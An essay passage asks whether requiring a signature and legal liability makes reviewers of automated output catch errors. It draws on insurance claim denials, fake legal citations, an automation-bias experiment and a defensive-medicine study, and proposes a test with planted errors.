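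A signature may mean even less when the signer has little time. Potter describes a separate lawsuit alleging that the insurer Cigna used its PxDx system to let doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second. If that is true, a licensed physician signed each denial without time to read the file. The Los Angeles court's attorneys, who had only minutes for each default judgment, also missed serious defects.

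These examples show that liability doesn't prevent every error, but they can't show how many it does prevent, because no database records the fake citations that lawyers catch before filing.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people check more carefully when they will have to answer for a mistake. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flight task with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of automation bias. But the participants weren't professionals, and being told to justify a decision in a laboratory is different from signing hundreds of notes a month.

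Most people in Charlotin's database have no lawyer, which also fits the reply, since they have no licence to lose. But they also lack legal training and access to good databases, so liability may explain little of the difference.

Evidence from medicine suggests that liability can lead doctors to provide more care without clearly improving patients' health. In *Defensive Medicine* (2019), Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber studied the US military health system, where active-duty patients treated at military facilities can't sue for negligence but other patients can. They estimated that removing the threat of a lawsuit reduced hospital spending by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. The study covers treatment rather than document review, so it is only indirect evidence.

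Liability probably works better for errors that other people are likely to notice. A lawyer who signs a brief risks a penalty only if someone notices an error. An opponent can discover an invented case in minutes, but no one may ever notice an omitted argument, so the fear of a sanction gives the lawyer little reason to look for it. Liability also can't help a reviewer find an error if she has no access to the source or no time to read it. An insurer that wants its physicians' signatures to prevent wrong denials would have to give them enough time for each file and stop penalising them for disagreeing with the software.

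A law firm or hospital could test how requiring a signature affects review. It could give two groups of reviewers the same drafts with planted errors, tell only one group that they must sign the result and take responsibility for it, and compare how many errors each group catches.
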